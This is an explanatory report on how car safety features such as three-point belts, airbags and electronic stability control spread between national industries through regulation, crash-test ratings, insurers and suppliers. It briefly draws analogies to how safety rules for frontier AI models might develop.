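# How Car Safety Features Spread Between Rival National Industries, and What This Implies for AI Safety Rules

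## How cars are approved for sale and why countries' rules differ

Vehicle safety regulations set the conditions a car must meet before a company may sell it in a country. They cover brakes, lights, seat belts, the strength of the body in a crash and, increasingly, the software that helps a driver steer and stop. Governments mostly wrote these rules separately. Many also have a national car industry to support, whose companies compete with foreign rivals.

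Rich countries have mostly ended up with similar safety equipment in their cars. A new family car in Germany, Japan or the United States now comes with three-point belts, front airbags and electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It usually also has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. All of these began as voluntary safety features, meaning equipment a carmaker fits that no law in that market yet requires. A few companies offered them first, rivals abroad copied them, and governments made most of them compulsory. No world authority could have ordered the companies or governments to do this. The way cars are approved for sale partly explains why it happened, because it determines who can require a new feature and who checks that it works.

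Four terms are easy to confuse. A standard is a technical specification of what to measure, how to measure it and often what result counts as a pass. Companies may ignore a standard until a law or a contract adopts it. A regulation is a legal text that companies must obey, and it is often little more than a standard made compulsory. (The United States calls its compulsory rules Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, or FMVSS, although they are regulations in this sense.) An approval is a public authority's decision that a particular model meets the regulations. A recall follows when cars already on the road turn out to be unreasonably dangerous or fail to meet the regulations. The maker must then repair the car, replace it or refund the owner, or in rare cases buy it back, according to *Vehicle Recalls*, a guide from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American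 vehicle safety regulator.

### One car through European type approval

European countries use type approval, a system in which a public authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the procedure. A carmaker with a new hatchback chooses one approval authority in one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and sends it a file describing the model. The carmaker may apply only once, so a company that is refused cannot take the same car to a more lenient country. It must also declare in its application that no other authority has turned the car down. These limits matter because one approval is valid across the Union, and other governments may not keep out a car that complies.

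The authority leaves most of the testing to technical services, which are testing organisations that it designates. They crash, brake and measure vehicles representative of the type. If a test allows a range of conditions, the technical service may pick any value in that range, which makes it harder for a company to tune the car to a single value. The technical service may also demand access to the car's software and algorithms. Belts, lamps and windows can have their own approvals, so much of the work can be done earlier and elsewhere. A maker that takes the step-by-step route collects those approvals before getting one for the whole vehicle.

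Before it issues that approval, the authority also checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the approved design. It must refuse approval if it finds that the car presents a serious safety risk, even if the car meets every requirement. After approval, the maker issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, vouching that the car matches the approved design. The certificate is signed by an employee with the authority to bind the company legally, and no dealer may sell the car without one.

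Checks continue after sale, on a modest scale. The authority that granted the approval must sample production, normally at least once every three years. A separate market surveillance authority in each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, and never fewer than five. In the larger countries, at least a fifth of the required tests must cover exhaust emissions. VDA, the German carmakers' association, reports that Germany plans to inspect 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term. The formula requires 70 tests for 2.8 million registrations, roughly the size of the German market. The European Commission, the Union's executive, also runs its own tests and may not hire the technical service that did the original ones.

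If the hatchback proves defective, the maker must immediately correct the fault, withdraw the car from sale or recall it, and inform the authority that approved it. Owners pay nothing for the repair. If the company is slow to act, a national authority can stop sales or order the recall itself. The authority then notifies the other member states, and if none objects within a month, all of them must take similar measures. Under the European Union's regulation, the Commission may also fine the company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

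### The same car in the United States

American law reverses the order. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the regulator writes the rules, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet them, and the regulator checks afterwards. This system is called self-certification. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2014) dates the first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard to February 1967 and states that the agency does not approve vehicles.

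To sell the hatchback there, the company goes through the FMVSS that apply to it and decides for itself what evidence is good enough. In NHTSA's *Interpretation ID* 11846.ZTV, a 1996 letter to a small Californian manufacturer, the agency's chief counsel explained that the statute requires cars to comply but does not require tests. The letter describes physical testing as the soundest method, but says that computer simulations, engineering studies or calculations can also support a certificate. The company should keep the data in case the agency asks for it. The law forbids a maker to issue a certificate that, exercising "reasonable care", it has reason to know is false. The company then fixes a certification label to each car and ships it, and no official has to see the model first. The duty also applies to very small producers and to vehicles that several companies build in stages. NTEA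 (2026), a trade association for the work truck industry, notes that makers can seek temporary exemptions from specific standards but that blanket exemptions do not exist.

The government's own testing begins once cars are on sale. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, the agency has since 1968 bought new cars from ordinary dealerships, so that it tests what a customer would get, and sent them to independent laboratories under contract. When a car appears to fail, the maker may inspect it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. If there are still strong signs of a violation, the agency opens a formal investigation and may tell the company that it should recall the cars. A company that refuses faces an initial decision, a public hearing and then a final decision by the head of the agency.

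Few cases need to go that far, because this system relies heavily on recalls and companies start most of them. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. The agency had no influence on the decision in 789 of them. The other 102 were much larger on average and covered 14.8 million vehicles, just over half the total, so counting recalls alone understates the effect of the regulator's pressure. Only 242 of the 891 recalls concerned a breach of an FMVSS; the other 649 concerned safety defects, which a car can have even if it meets every standard. Makers must notify owners within 60 days of reporting the problem, and dealers do the repair free of charge, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* (2026). Owners still have to bring the car in, and the average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 was 73.4 percent.

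Europeans tend to find self-certification lax. In *Homologation*, the engineer David Twohig (2025) compares it to letting drunk drivers judge their own sobriety. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a manufacturer that misjudges faces a recall, civil penalties and lawsuits. European testing is also not always independent of the manufacturer. The law lets a technical service supervise tests at the manufacturer's own site, and for some requirements an accredited laboratory inside the company may do the testing. Prior approval also does not reliably stop a company that sets out to cheat. The Volkswagen diesels that American authorities exposed in 2015 had official certificates in both Europe and the United States, which does require prior approval for exhaust emissions. Their software recognised the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only then. European law now expressly forbids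 such designs. It is hard to tell from the legal rules alone which system produces safer cars.

### Why the rules stayed apart

In China, the largest car market, a company also needs permission before it can sell a model. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must list the model, and the car must meet compulsory national standards. So there are at least three big sets of rules, partly for historical reasons. European governments began to align their rules in the 1950s so that cars and parts could cross their many borders. In 1966, the US Congress passed a law for a single large market with its own carmakers and driving habits. By the time anyone seriously tried to combine the European and American rules, factories, laboratories and crash-test dummies already matched one set or the other, and changing them would have cost money without an obvious gain in safety.

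The two procedures also suit different kinds of rule. American law requires each FMVSS to be objective, which is necessary if companies are to judge their own compliance and perhaps defend that judgement in court. An approval authority can work with vaguer requirements because its officials can ask for more evidence. NHTSA issues no approvals for a European authority to accept, and a European approval does not release a manufacturer from its duty to certify to the FMVSS. A company that wants to sell one design on both continents must therefore satisfy both sets of rules, including where they differ on headlamps and crash-test dummies.

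Both systems allow voluntary features. The FMVSS set a minimum level of performance, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice on testing, and a maker may generally add features beyond that. If an invention conflicts with an existing European rule, a national authority can approve the car if the maker proves at least equivalent safety, but the Commission must authorise the exemption. Until it does, the approval is valid only in that country and in any others that choose to accept it. Authorities enforce mandatory features through the same approval process. Once a new requirement applies to all new cars in the Union, older approvals lapse unless the authority can extend them, and companies get a limited period, 12 months for complete vehicles, to sell a limited stock of the affected cars.

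Several other bodies work alongside these regulators. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations body in Geneva where governments write shared vehicle rules under two treaties. Members of the first accept each other's approvals, while members of the second, including the United States and China, share only the technical text. New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs) crash-test cars and publish star ratings. Euro NCAP is the best known in Europe, and NHTSA runs the American one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, runs tougher tests of its own.

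### Whom a safety feature protects

Buyers will pay most readily for equipment that protects themselves and their families, so we would expect competition to spread seat belts and airbags much faster than softer bonnets, which give way under a pedestrian's head. Some features protect people both inside and outside the car. Automatic braking, for example, can prevent a crash for the driver and may save a cyclist's life. Other choices protect the occupants but endanger other people. A heavier car tends to be safer for its occupants but more dangerous for people in a lighter car it hits.

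The American statute, as NHTSA quotes it, defines vehicle safety as performance that "protects the public" against unreasonable risk. The public includes people who did not choose the car, but someone has to act on their behalf, whether a government, an insurer that pays for injured strangers, or a rating scheme that includes pedestrian protection in its scores. For any safety measure, it helps to ask early who benefits and whether they are also the ones paying for it.

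Safety features have spread between countries in several ways. Carmakers copy features that help rivals sell cars, often using parts from the same supplier, since a company that makes stability control for one brand is willing to sell it to others. Published crash ratings and insurance premiums favor better-equipped cars. Carmakers sometimes jointly promise to fit a feature by a certain date. Governments write common rules at WP.29, or agree to mutual recognition, accepting products approved under each other's procedures or standards. A large market with strict rules can also change cars elsewhere, because companies prefer to build one version. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the strict market is the European Union.

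People compare AI with the car industry because the two have similar competitors and risks. A small number of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete across a political divide, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the American side and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu on the Chinese side. Their products can harm people who never bought them, and each government worries that strict rules at home would give the other country the lead. As with cars, customers will pay for a model that works better for them, such as one that makes fewer mistakes, but have little reason to pay extra for one that protects bystanders, such as by refusing to help somebody attack a power grid. The nearest equivalent to a crash test is a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break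 into a computer network. Recalls have no such equivalent for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot retrieve copies from other people's machines. Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models in this form.

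## How seat belts, airbags and stability control spread before and after the law required them

Seat belts, airbags and stability control all began as voluntary safety features but spread in different ways. Volvo gave away its belt design, but most rivals still waited for a law. American carmakers resisted airbags for over a decade. Stability control spread so fast without regulation that by 2009 the Australian government had to consider whether a rule was still worthwhile.

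### Seat belts

Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, designed the modern three-point belt for Volvo in the late 1950s. Few carmakers fitted belts then, and the usual ones ran across the hips or diagonally over the body. Bohlin's belt held both hips and chest, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo sold the first car with it on 13 August 1959, and the American patent application followed four days later, according to TheCollector's *How Did Nils Bohlin Change the Auto Industry?* Another type of three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the examiners were unsure about granting a patent.

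Volvo put three-point belts in cars for its home market first, had them in the front seats of all its cars by 1963, and let every other carmaker use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the design with saving that many people. The free patent removed the cost of a licence and the risk of a lawsuit, but it did not create demand for belts. Rivals could already have fitted simple lap belts without Volvo's permission, and most had not. The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt* describes early resistance from the industry and the public, including rumours that a strap so close to the neck was dangerous.

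Legislators supplied much of the pressure to fit seat belts. Wisconsin required front belts in new cars from the 1962 model year, other states followed, and by 1964 American companies were fitting front lap belts as standard. The first federal belt standard, published in February 1967, required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats of new cars from January 1968.

Volvo also provided evidence that the belt worked. In 1967 Bohlin presented an analysis of 28,000 accidents at an American conference on crash research. The belt reduced injuries by between 0 and 90 percent, depending on the speed and the type of injury. No belted person had died in a crash below 60 mph, though unbelted people had died at every speed. The American standard requiring belts had appeared eight months before the conference, which took place in October, so Lemelson-MIT's claim that the paper helped inspire it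 is doubtful. The paper is more likely to have helped in countries that had not yet decided whether to require belts.

People also have to wear their belts, and carmakers could do little by themselves to make them. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people to wear belts in 1970, and the other Australian states had followed by early 1972. West Germany made wearing belts compulsory in 1976 but fined nobody until 1984. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA), dates the requirement for three-point belts on every seat to July 2004, 45 years after Bohlin's first belt went on sale.

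Carmakers later increased seat belt use by adding a reminder that beeps until people buckle up. Lie (2012), in *Managing Traffic Safety*, compared belt use in cars with and without reminders in eleven European cities. Depending on the city, 69.6 to 96.9 percent of drivers wore belts in cars without a reminder, and 92.6 to 99.8 percent did in cars with one. The European Union has required reminders in new cars since 2014.

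### Airbags

American regulators called the airbag a passive restraint because it works even if the occupant does nothing. They wanted passive restraints because few Americans wore seat belts, only about one in seven in the early 1980s. General Motors built around 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags for fleet customers in 1973, then offered airbags as an option on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles for the 1974 to 1976 model years. It had prepared to make 100,000 such cars a year but sold about 10,000 in total. Other carmakers took this as proof that customers would not pay for airbags.

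NHTSA had meanwhile first proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969, but for the next decade the agency, the courts and successive transport secretaries postponed or rewrote the rule. Under one stopgap, many 1974 cars would not start until the front occupants had buckled their belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress forbade NHTSA to require it. In 1977 the government ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, arguing that carmakers would comply by fitting cheap automatic belts that owners would detach.

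Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled against the government. The justices reasoned that if automatic belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, and it had given no reason for ignoring them. The Court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The ruling required the agency only to reconsider, and in 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule phasing in passive restraints between the 1987 and 1990 model years. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring belt use. Carmakers therefore lobbied for belt laws, and many states passed them, but not enough of the laws met the federal criteria.

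Companies could still choose automatic belts, and many did, but Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars by 1990. Airbags soon became a selling point. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring them, which took full effect for cars built from September 1997 and for light trucks a year later. By then most new cars had them.

Car companies risked lawsuits whether or not they fitted airbags, either from people the bags injured or from people they might have saved. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court largely removed the risk of being sued for leaving airbags out of older cars. It barred a claim over a 1987 Accord without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let companies choose among restraints.

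The airbag arrived in Germany as a luxury feature, which Mercedes-Benz offered in its S-Class from 1981. The company paired it with a device that tightened the seat belt in a crash, and presented the airbag as a supplement to the belt. Rivals copied it, and specialist suppliers sold inflators and crash sensors to any company that wanted them. European law limits the forces on a test dummy in a frontal crash but has never specifically required frontal airbags. Carmakers found that airbags helped them meet those limits and earn good crash-test ratings.

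These different origins produced different airbags. The American standard included a crash into a rigid wall at up to 30 mph with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. A bag that must stop a man by itself has to be large and inflate hard. European tests used belted dummies, so European engineers could use a smaller, gentler bag. In low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, the powerful American bags killed nearly 300 people, many of them children or short drivers sitting close to the wheel. Most of the cars involved were from before the 1998 model year. NHTSA allowed weaker bags from 1997, and in 2000 it lowered the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph and added tests with dummies representing small women and children. But it kept an unbelted test, so a company selling one model on both continents must still meet a requirement that European regulators never set.

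### How stability control works

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is actually turning. When NHTSA made the system compulsory, it explained the principle in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) using the example of a car driving around a large circle. If the car takes ten seconds to go halfway round, it turns through 180 degrees, so its yaw rate (how fast it rotates about a vertical axis) is 18 degrees per second. Doubling the speed on the same circle doubles the yaw rate and quadruples the sideways acceleration.

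A car following a curve of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of a = v²/r and should rotate at v/r, which equals a/v. The computer calculates this expected yaw rate from sensor readings of a and v, then compares it with the actual yaw rate measured by another sensor. If the two begin to differ, the driver is losing control, often before noticing it.

The system then brakes one wheel. If the rear starts to slide outward in a left-hand bend, the nose is turning too fast, so the system brakes the right front wheel to pull it back. If the front slides instead and the car runs wide, the system brakes the left rear wheel to turn the nose further into the bend. It can also cut engine power. An expert might correct the first kind of slide by briefly steering right, but most people in a panic do not. The system cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave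 the road, and it does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

### From luxury cars to small ones

Bosch, the German parts supplier, developed stability control with Mercedes-Benz, which put it in its large coupé in 1995. Toyota introduced its own version in Japan the same year. Stability control needs the valves, pump and wheel sensors of anti-lock brakes, which many cars already had. Much of the extra work was adding a few more sensors and developing software. NHTSA later estimated the cost at $111 for a car with anti-lock brakes and $479 for a car without them. Bosch and its competitors could sell the same basic unit to many carmakers and spread the development cost across them.

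Stability control became standard on a fairly small family car, the Mercedes A-Class, after a public embarrassment. In October 1997 a journalist from the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* swerved a new A-Class at about 60 km/h, as if to avoid a moose, and the car rolled over. Mercedes first played the incident down, then stopped deliveries for about three months, changed the suspension, made stability control standard on every A-Class and refitted the cars it had already sold. Buyers of many larger cars still could not get the feature, and the rest of the market was slow to follow. The European Commission's *Electronic stability control*, written when Swedish figures for 2006 were the latest available, describes it as standard on many mid-priced and expensive models, but not on small cars.

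Sweden adopted stability control much faster than its neighbours. About 15 percent of new cars there had it when the authorities began promoting it in 2003, and over 90 percent had it four years later, although no law required it. The Swedish Road Administration, insurers and carmakers took part in the campaign. Claes Tingvall, then the administration's director of traffic safety, told Mathioudakis (2005), in *Control order*, that hardly anyone had known in the late 1990s what the system could do, and that demand rose quickly once researchers published results from real crashes in early 2003. Fleet buyers also added to demand. Employers had a legal duty to look after staff who drove for work, and Tingvall thought that people would now criticise a fleet manager who left the system out.

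Swedish winters were icy before 2003 too, and the equipment was already on the market. The main changes in those four years were in what buyers knew and what large customers asked for. The same campaign might have done less in Spain, though, because Swedish drivers face ice for months, which makes an anti-skid system easier to sell. Europe's average fitment rate was only 50 percent in 2007, according to RoadSafe's *ESC fitment rates rise ahead of 2011 deadline* (2009).

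Carmakers also left stability control out where customers did not ask for it. Tingvall complained that Toyota and Ford did not offer it on the Australian Yaris and Focus, although it was standard on the same models in many European countries. The companies had already paid for the engineering, so the decision had more to do with local competition than with technical ability.

### What the crash studies found

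Researchers rarely know how far each car has been driven, so they cannot calculate crashes per mile. Most early studies of stability control instead used a method called induced exposure, which compares crashes that the system might prevent, such as skids, with crashes that it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. The number of unaffected crashes roughly measures how much the cars are on the road. If cars with the system have 60 skids for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and similar cars without it have 100, the estimated reduction in skids is 40 percent.

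Lie applied this approach to Swedish police records, comparing cars of similar or identical models with and without stability control. Stability control reduced injury crashes of almost all types by 16.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7.4 to 25.0) and serious and fatal crashes by 21.6 percent (8.8 to 34.4). Serious and fatal crashes in which the driver lost control fell by 56.2 percent on wet roads and 49.2 percent on ice or snow, although both intervals were wide. Lie estimated that if every car had been equipped, Sweden could have avoided 80 to 100 of its roughly 500 annual deaths in vehicles.

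The American regulator NHTSA estimated in 2007 that stability control would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). It expected larger reductions in rollovers in these crashes, the type that worried Americans most, at 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs. The agency drew on research from Sweden, Germany and Japan as well as its own, so foreign crash evidence helped to justify an American rule.

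One weakness of these comparisons is that people who chose an optional safety system in 2002 may have been more careful drivers to begin with. NHTSA's updated *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) avoided that problem by excluding cars on which the system was optional. It covered 136 models that went from having no stability control to having it as standard without other major safety changes, and compared how often cars with and without it appeared in police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. After adjusting for body type and travel speed, it found that equipped cars had a 47.7 percent lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover. The unequipped cars were mostly older copies of the same models, so their age or their owners might explain some of the gap.

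Webb's estimate is lower than the 2007 estimates, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Other reviews also found large effects. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, concludes from 15 international studies that ordinary cars with the system have a 30 to 50 percent lower risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. The exact number remains debatable, but regulators did not need it because the system was cheap enough to be worth fitting even at the lower estimates.

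### From an American rule to a shared text

In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule to reduce rollovers and gave it until April 2009. NHTSA issued the rule, FMVSS 126, two years early, in April 2007. Each large manufacturer had to fit stability control to 55 percent of its light vehicles in the year starting September 2008, 75 percent the next year, 95 percent the year after, and practically all of them from September 2011. The draft rule had set the first three figures at 30, 60 and 90 percent, but NHTSA raised them after seeing from the companies' production plans that they could go faster.

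The rule combines a test with a list of required equipment. In the test, a machine steers a coasting car sharply one way and then the other at 50 mph. One second after the wheel returns to straight ahead, the car's yaw rate must have fallen to at most 35 percent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds to at most 20 percent. A car that hardly responds to steering could pass this easily, so the rule also requires every car tested to move sideways by a minimum distance. NHTSA could not find a repeatable test for a car that runs wide, and it believed that companies could pass almost any single test without real stability control, so it wrote the necessary parts and functions into the rule and reserved the right to inspect a maker's technical documents.

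Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who then led the consumer group Public Citizen, objected in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007) that the standard required less than companies were already installing. She warned that it might lead them to drop the better systems. NHTSA answered that the minimum matched the capabilities of current production systems and that manufacturers were unlikely to remove functions they had already built in.

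The American text then became the basis of a global technical regulation (GTR), a vehicle rule made under the 1998 Agreement that each country must still put into its own law. UNECE (2008), the United Nations commission that hosts the vehicle forum, records that members established GTR 8 by consensus on 26 June 2008, with the United States, China, the European Community, Japan and India voting for it. Their votes did not commit them to requiring the equipment. India's delegate added that his country had no accident data on stability control and would need a cost-benefit study before introducing it.

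The forum gave governments a common text, GTR 8, within about 15 months of the American rule, but it could not make them use it. Members of the 1958 Agreement, which accept each other's approvals, copied most of GTR 8 into their existing braking regulation. The regulation set out how stability control must perform where a car had it, but let each government decide whether to require it. The European Parliament voted in March 2009 to require it on new types of vehicle from November 2011 and on all new vehicles from November 2014. Some years later, Global NCAP, a charity that supports crash-test programmes, counted 13 countries in the G20 group of large economies that applied the UN rule. It noted that China, by then the largest producer of passenger cars, still had no requirement.

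### Whether the law led or followed

The law mostly followed carmakers' own adoption of stability control. They had fitted it to about 29 percent of American light vehicles in the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011 without a rule. NHTSA expected the system to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It credited only 1,547 to 2,534 of those, between a quarter and three-tenths, to its own rule, which covered the vehicles that companies had not planned to equip. Because carmakers already planned to equip most vehicles, the rule added only $58 to the cost of an average vehicle.

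The voluntary share may have been smaller than it looks. Congress had ordered a rollover rule before NHTSA collected those production plans, so some companies may have been preparing for a requirement they expected. The Australian Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development and Local Government's *Regulation Impact Statement for the Control of Vehicle Stability* (2009) says that much of the worldwide increase was probably at least partly in anticipation of mandates. Nobody can observe what carmakers would have done if no government had been likely to act.

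Australia shows what a rule can add when voluntary fitting is already common. The share of new cars and SUVs with stability control rose from almost nothing in 2000 to 60 percent in June 2008, and the industry expected it to reach 90 to 95 percent within a few years. The department still found a rule worthwhile. It estimated that even if voluntary fitting settled at 95 percent, a requirement would save 128 lives over thirty years and return 1.6 dollars for every dollar spent. If companies reached 100 percent by themselves soon afterwards, the rule would save about 15 lives. It would also stop companies from dropping the feature in a recession, or new competitors from selling cheap cars without it.

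Demand for stability control had risen so quickly that engineers and production capacity were short worldwide, and the department warned that starting the rule earlier would keep some models off the market. Australia bought about a quarter of its imported cars from the European Union and only about 4 percent from the United States, so it followed the European timetable. The state of Victoria had been drafting its own rule. The carmakers' association, the Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries (2009), responded that over 65 percent of new cars already had the system and pointed to the national rule that the federal minister had just announced.

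The law made more difference where buyers cared less about the feature. The first Australian rule did not cover vans and utility vehicles, and only about 45 percent of new ones had stability control in 2012, according to the Department of Infrastructure and Regional Development's *Regulation Impact Statement* (2013). In the United States, NHTSA (2015) expected that without a rule 80 percent of new large buses but only 34 percent of new truck tractors would have it in 2018. The buyer of a truck is often a company rather than the driver, and a rollover may harm the owner less than it harms the driver or other people on the road.

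Belts and airbags fit this pattern only in part. American laws requiring belts came ahead of demand, because few customers asked for belts and fewer wore them. Regulators threatened for years to require airbags before companies found that customers would pay for them, and airbags were already spreading by the time Congress acted. Europe got its airbags largely without a mandate, after the American dispute had helped to create an industry that could supply them. In all three cases, a company could earn money or avoid embarrassment by adding the feature, and it lost little by letting competitors have it too. The free belt patent is the clearest example, but suppliers selling to all carmakers probably spread more equipment across borders than free sharing did.

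### How long a feature takes to reach the road

A rule that requires a safety feature only in new cars spreads it through the fleet as owners replace their old ones. Suppose owners replace 6.7 percent of all cars each year, or one in fifteen, and every new car has the feature. If cars of all ages are equally likely to be replaced, the share of cars with the feature after t years is 1 − 0.933^t. That gives 50 percent after ten years, 90 percent after 33 and 95 percent after 43. Owners tend to scrap the oldest cars first, so the feature spreads faster than this. If they always scrapped the oldest first, it would reach half the fleet in seven and a half years and all of it in fifteen.

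Carmakers usually add a feature to new cars gradually. If the share of new cars with the feature rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over 17 years, about as long as stability control took in the United States, then by the same arithmetic only around two-fifths of all cars on the road will have it at the end of that period. A few years' head start on new cars, such as Sweden had, therefore makes a large difference later.

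The Highway Loss Data Institute, the research affiliate of the American insurers' crash-testing institute, has published less optimistic numbers. According to *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), it assumed about 10 million new passenger cars a year and 240 million registered vehicles, so replacing them all would take at least 24 years even if a feature were standard from the first day. New features usually start as expensive options, and they typically need three decades or more to reach 95 percent of vehicles. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported in 2018 that the institute expected rear cameras to reach 95 percent in 2039 and automatic emergency braking to do so in 2045. American law has required rear cameras on all new light vehicles since May 2018, so the forecast implies 21 years from a complete mandate to an almost complete fleet, which lies between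 the two simple calculations above.

The delay was similar in Europe. SWOV estimates that 57 percent of Dutch cars had stability control in 2020, six years after the European requirement covered all new vehicles and 25 years after Mercedes introduced it. Software that a company runs on its own servers avoids this delay because the company can change it for every user at once. Downloaded copies of an open-weight AI model are more like old cars, since they can stay in use without newer safety features, but they do not wear out.

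Governments and companies have little control over how long people keep their cars, but they can shorten the time it takes for a feature to reach every new car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that carmakers were improving crash protection about three times as fast as in the mid-1990s. It lists government mandates, voluntary commitments by manufacturers and independent safety ratings as strong influences on the pace.

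## How crash-test ratings and insurers push carmakers to add safety features

Car buyers can compare seats and fuel consumption in a showroom, but they cannot see how the steering column will move in a crash. A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) crash-tests cars and publishes the results, usually as star ratings. The ratings have no legal force, and a one-star car can meet every regulation. But a competitor with five stars will advertise them, and carmakers often change their cars to avoid that comparison.

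### From the crash to the stars

Testers first choose which types of crash to test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American insurers' testing body, introduced its small overlap test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. By then almost every model did well in the institute's older moderate overlap test, where 40 percent of the front hits. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated cars. The impact often misses the car's main front beams, so the passenger compartment absorbs much more of the energy.

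Engineers then crash a car with dummies in it and turn the measurements into a grade. In NHTSA's frontal test, the car hits a rigid wall at 35 mph, and the agency converts readings from the dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs into a probability p of serious injury to each. The chance of at least one such injury, treating the four as independent, is P = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh). NHTSA divides P by 15 percent, roughly the average for cars when it set the scale. A result below 0.67 earns five stars, and one from 0.67 to just under 1 earns four. Suppose the four probabilities are 3, 5, 4 and 2 percent. P is then 13.3 percent, the ratio is 0.89 and the car gets four stars. If a design change cuts the neck probability to 1 percent, P falls to 9.7 percent and the car gets five stars.

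IIHS relies more on its engineers' judgement. They measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, read the dummy's instruments and study how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. IIHS explains that paint on the dummy marks whatever it hits. IIHS then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Frontal crash ratings can only be used to compare cars of similar size. When a car hits a fixed barrier, the energy it has to absorb depends on its own weight, so a small car with a top rating can still do badly against a heavy SUV. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* warns against using the ratings to compare the two. The ratings also don't measure the harm the SUV does to the small car.

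Two recent American cases show how directly carmakers may respond to ratings. The Nissan Kicks, a small SUV, was rated poor in the moderate overlap test, which since 2022 has also assessed protection in the back seat. Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026, and IIHS (2026) now rates cars built after that as good and gives them an award. Kia made a similar change to the headlights of its 2027 Telluride, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). Early cars had headlights rated marginal, and only cars built after June 2026, which have headlights rated good, qualify for an award. Other companies have been slower to respond, and the Audi Q3 and Chevrolet Trailblazer still had poor moderate overlap ratings in October 2026.

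Large customers add to the pressure. Since 2011 the Australian government has generally required five stars for the passenger cars it buys, so carmakers that want to sell to this large fleet usually need the otherwise voluntary rating.

### How the programmes spread

NHTSA set up the first programme in 1978 under a 1972 consumer information law and began frontal tests in 1979, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). It crashed cars at 35 mph, while the legally required test used 30 mph, so the cars had to absorb about 36 percent more energy. Other countries copied the idea but mostly wrote their own tests.

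| Programme | Began | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| United States (NHTSA) | 1979 | Federal government |
| Australia, later with New Zealand (ANCAP) | 1993 | Governments, motoring clubs and insurers |
| Japan (JNCAP) | 1995 | Government |
| Europe (Euro NCAP) | 1997 | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers; carmakers can sponsor tests |
| South Korea (KNCAP) | 1999 | Government |
| China (C-NCAP) | 2006 | A state-owned vehicle testing company |
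| Latin America (Latin NCAP) | 2010 | Charities, motoring clubs and development funders; carmakers can sponsor tests |
| India (Bharat NCAP) | 2023 | The maker of the car tested |

Euro NCAP became the model for many other crash-test programmes, and even the older Australian programme later adopted its tests. European carmakers attacked its first results in 1997 and said that no car could earn four stars. Volvo's S40 did so within months. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it that year.

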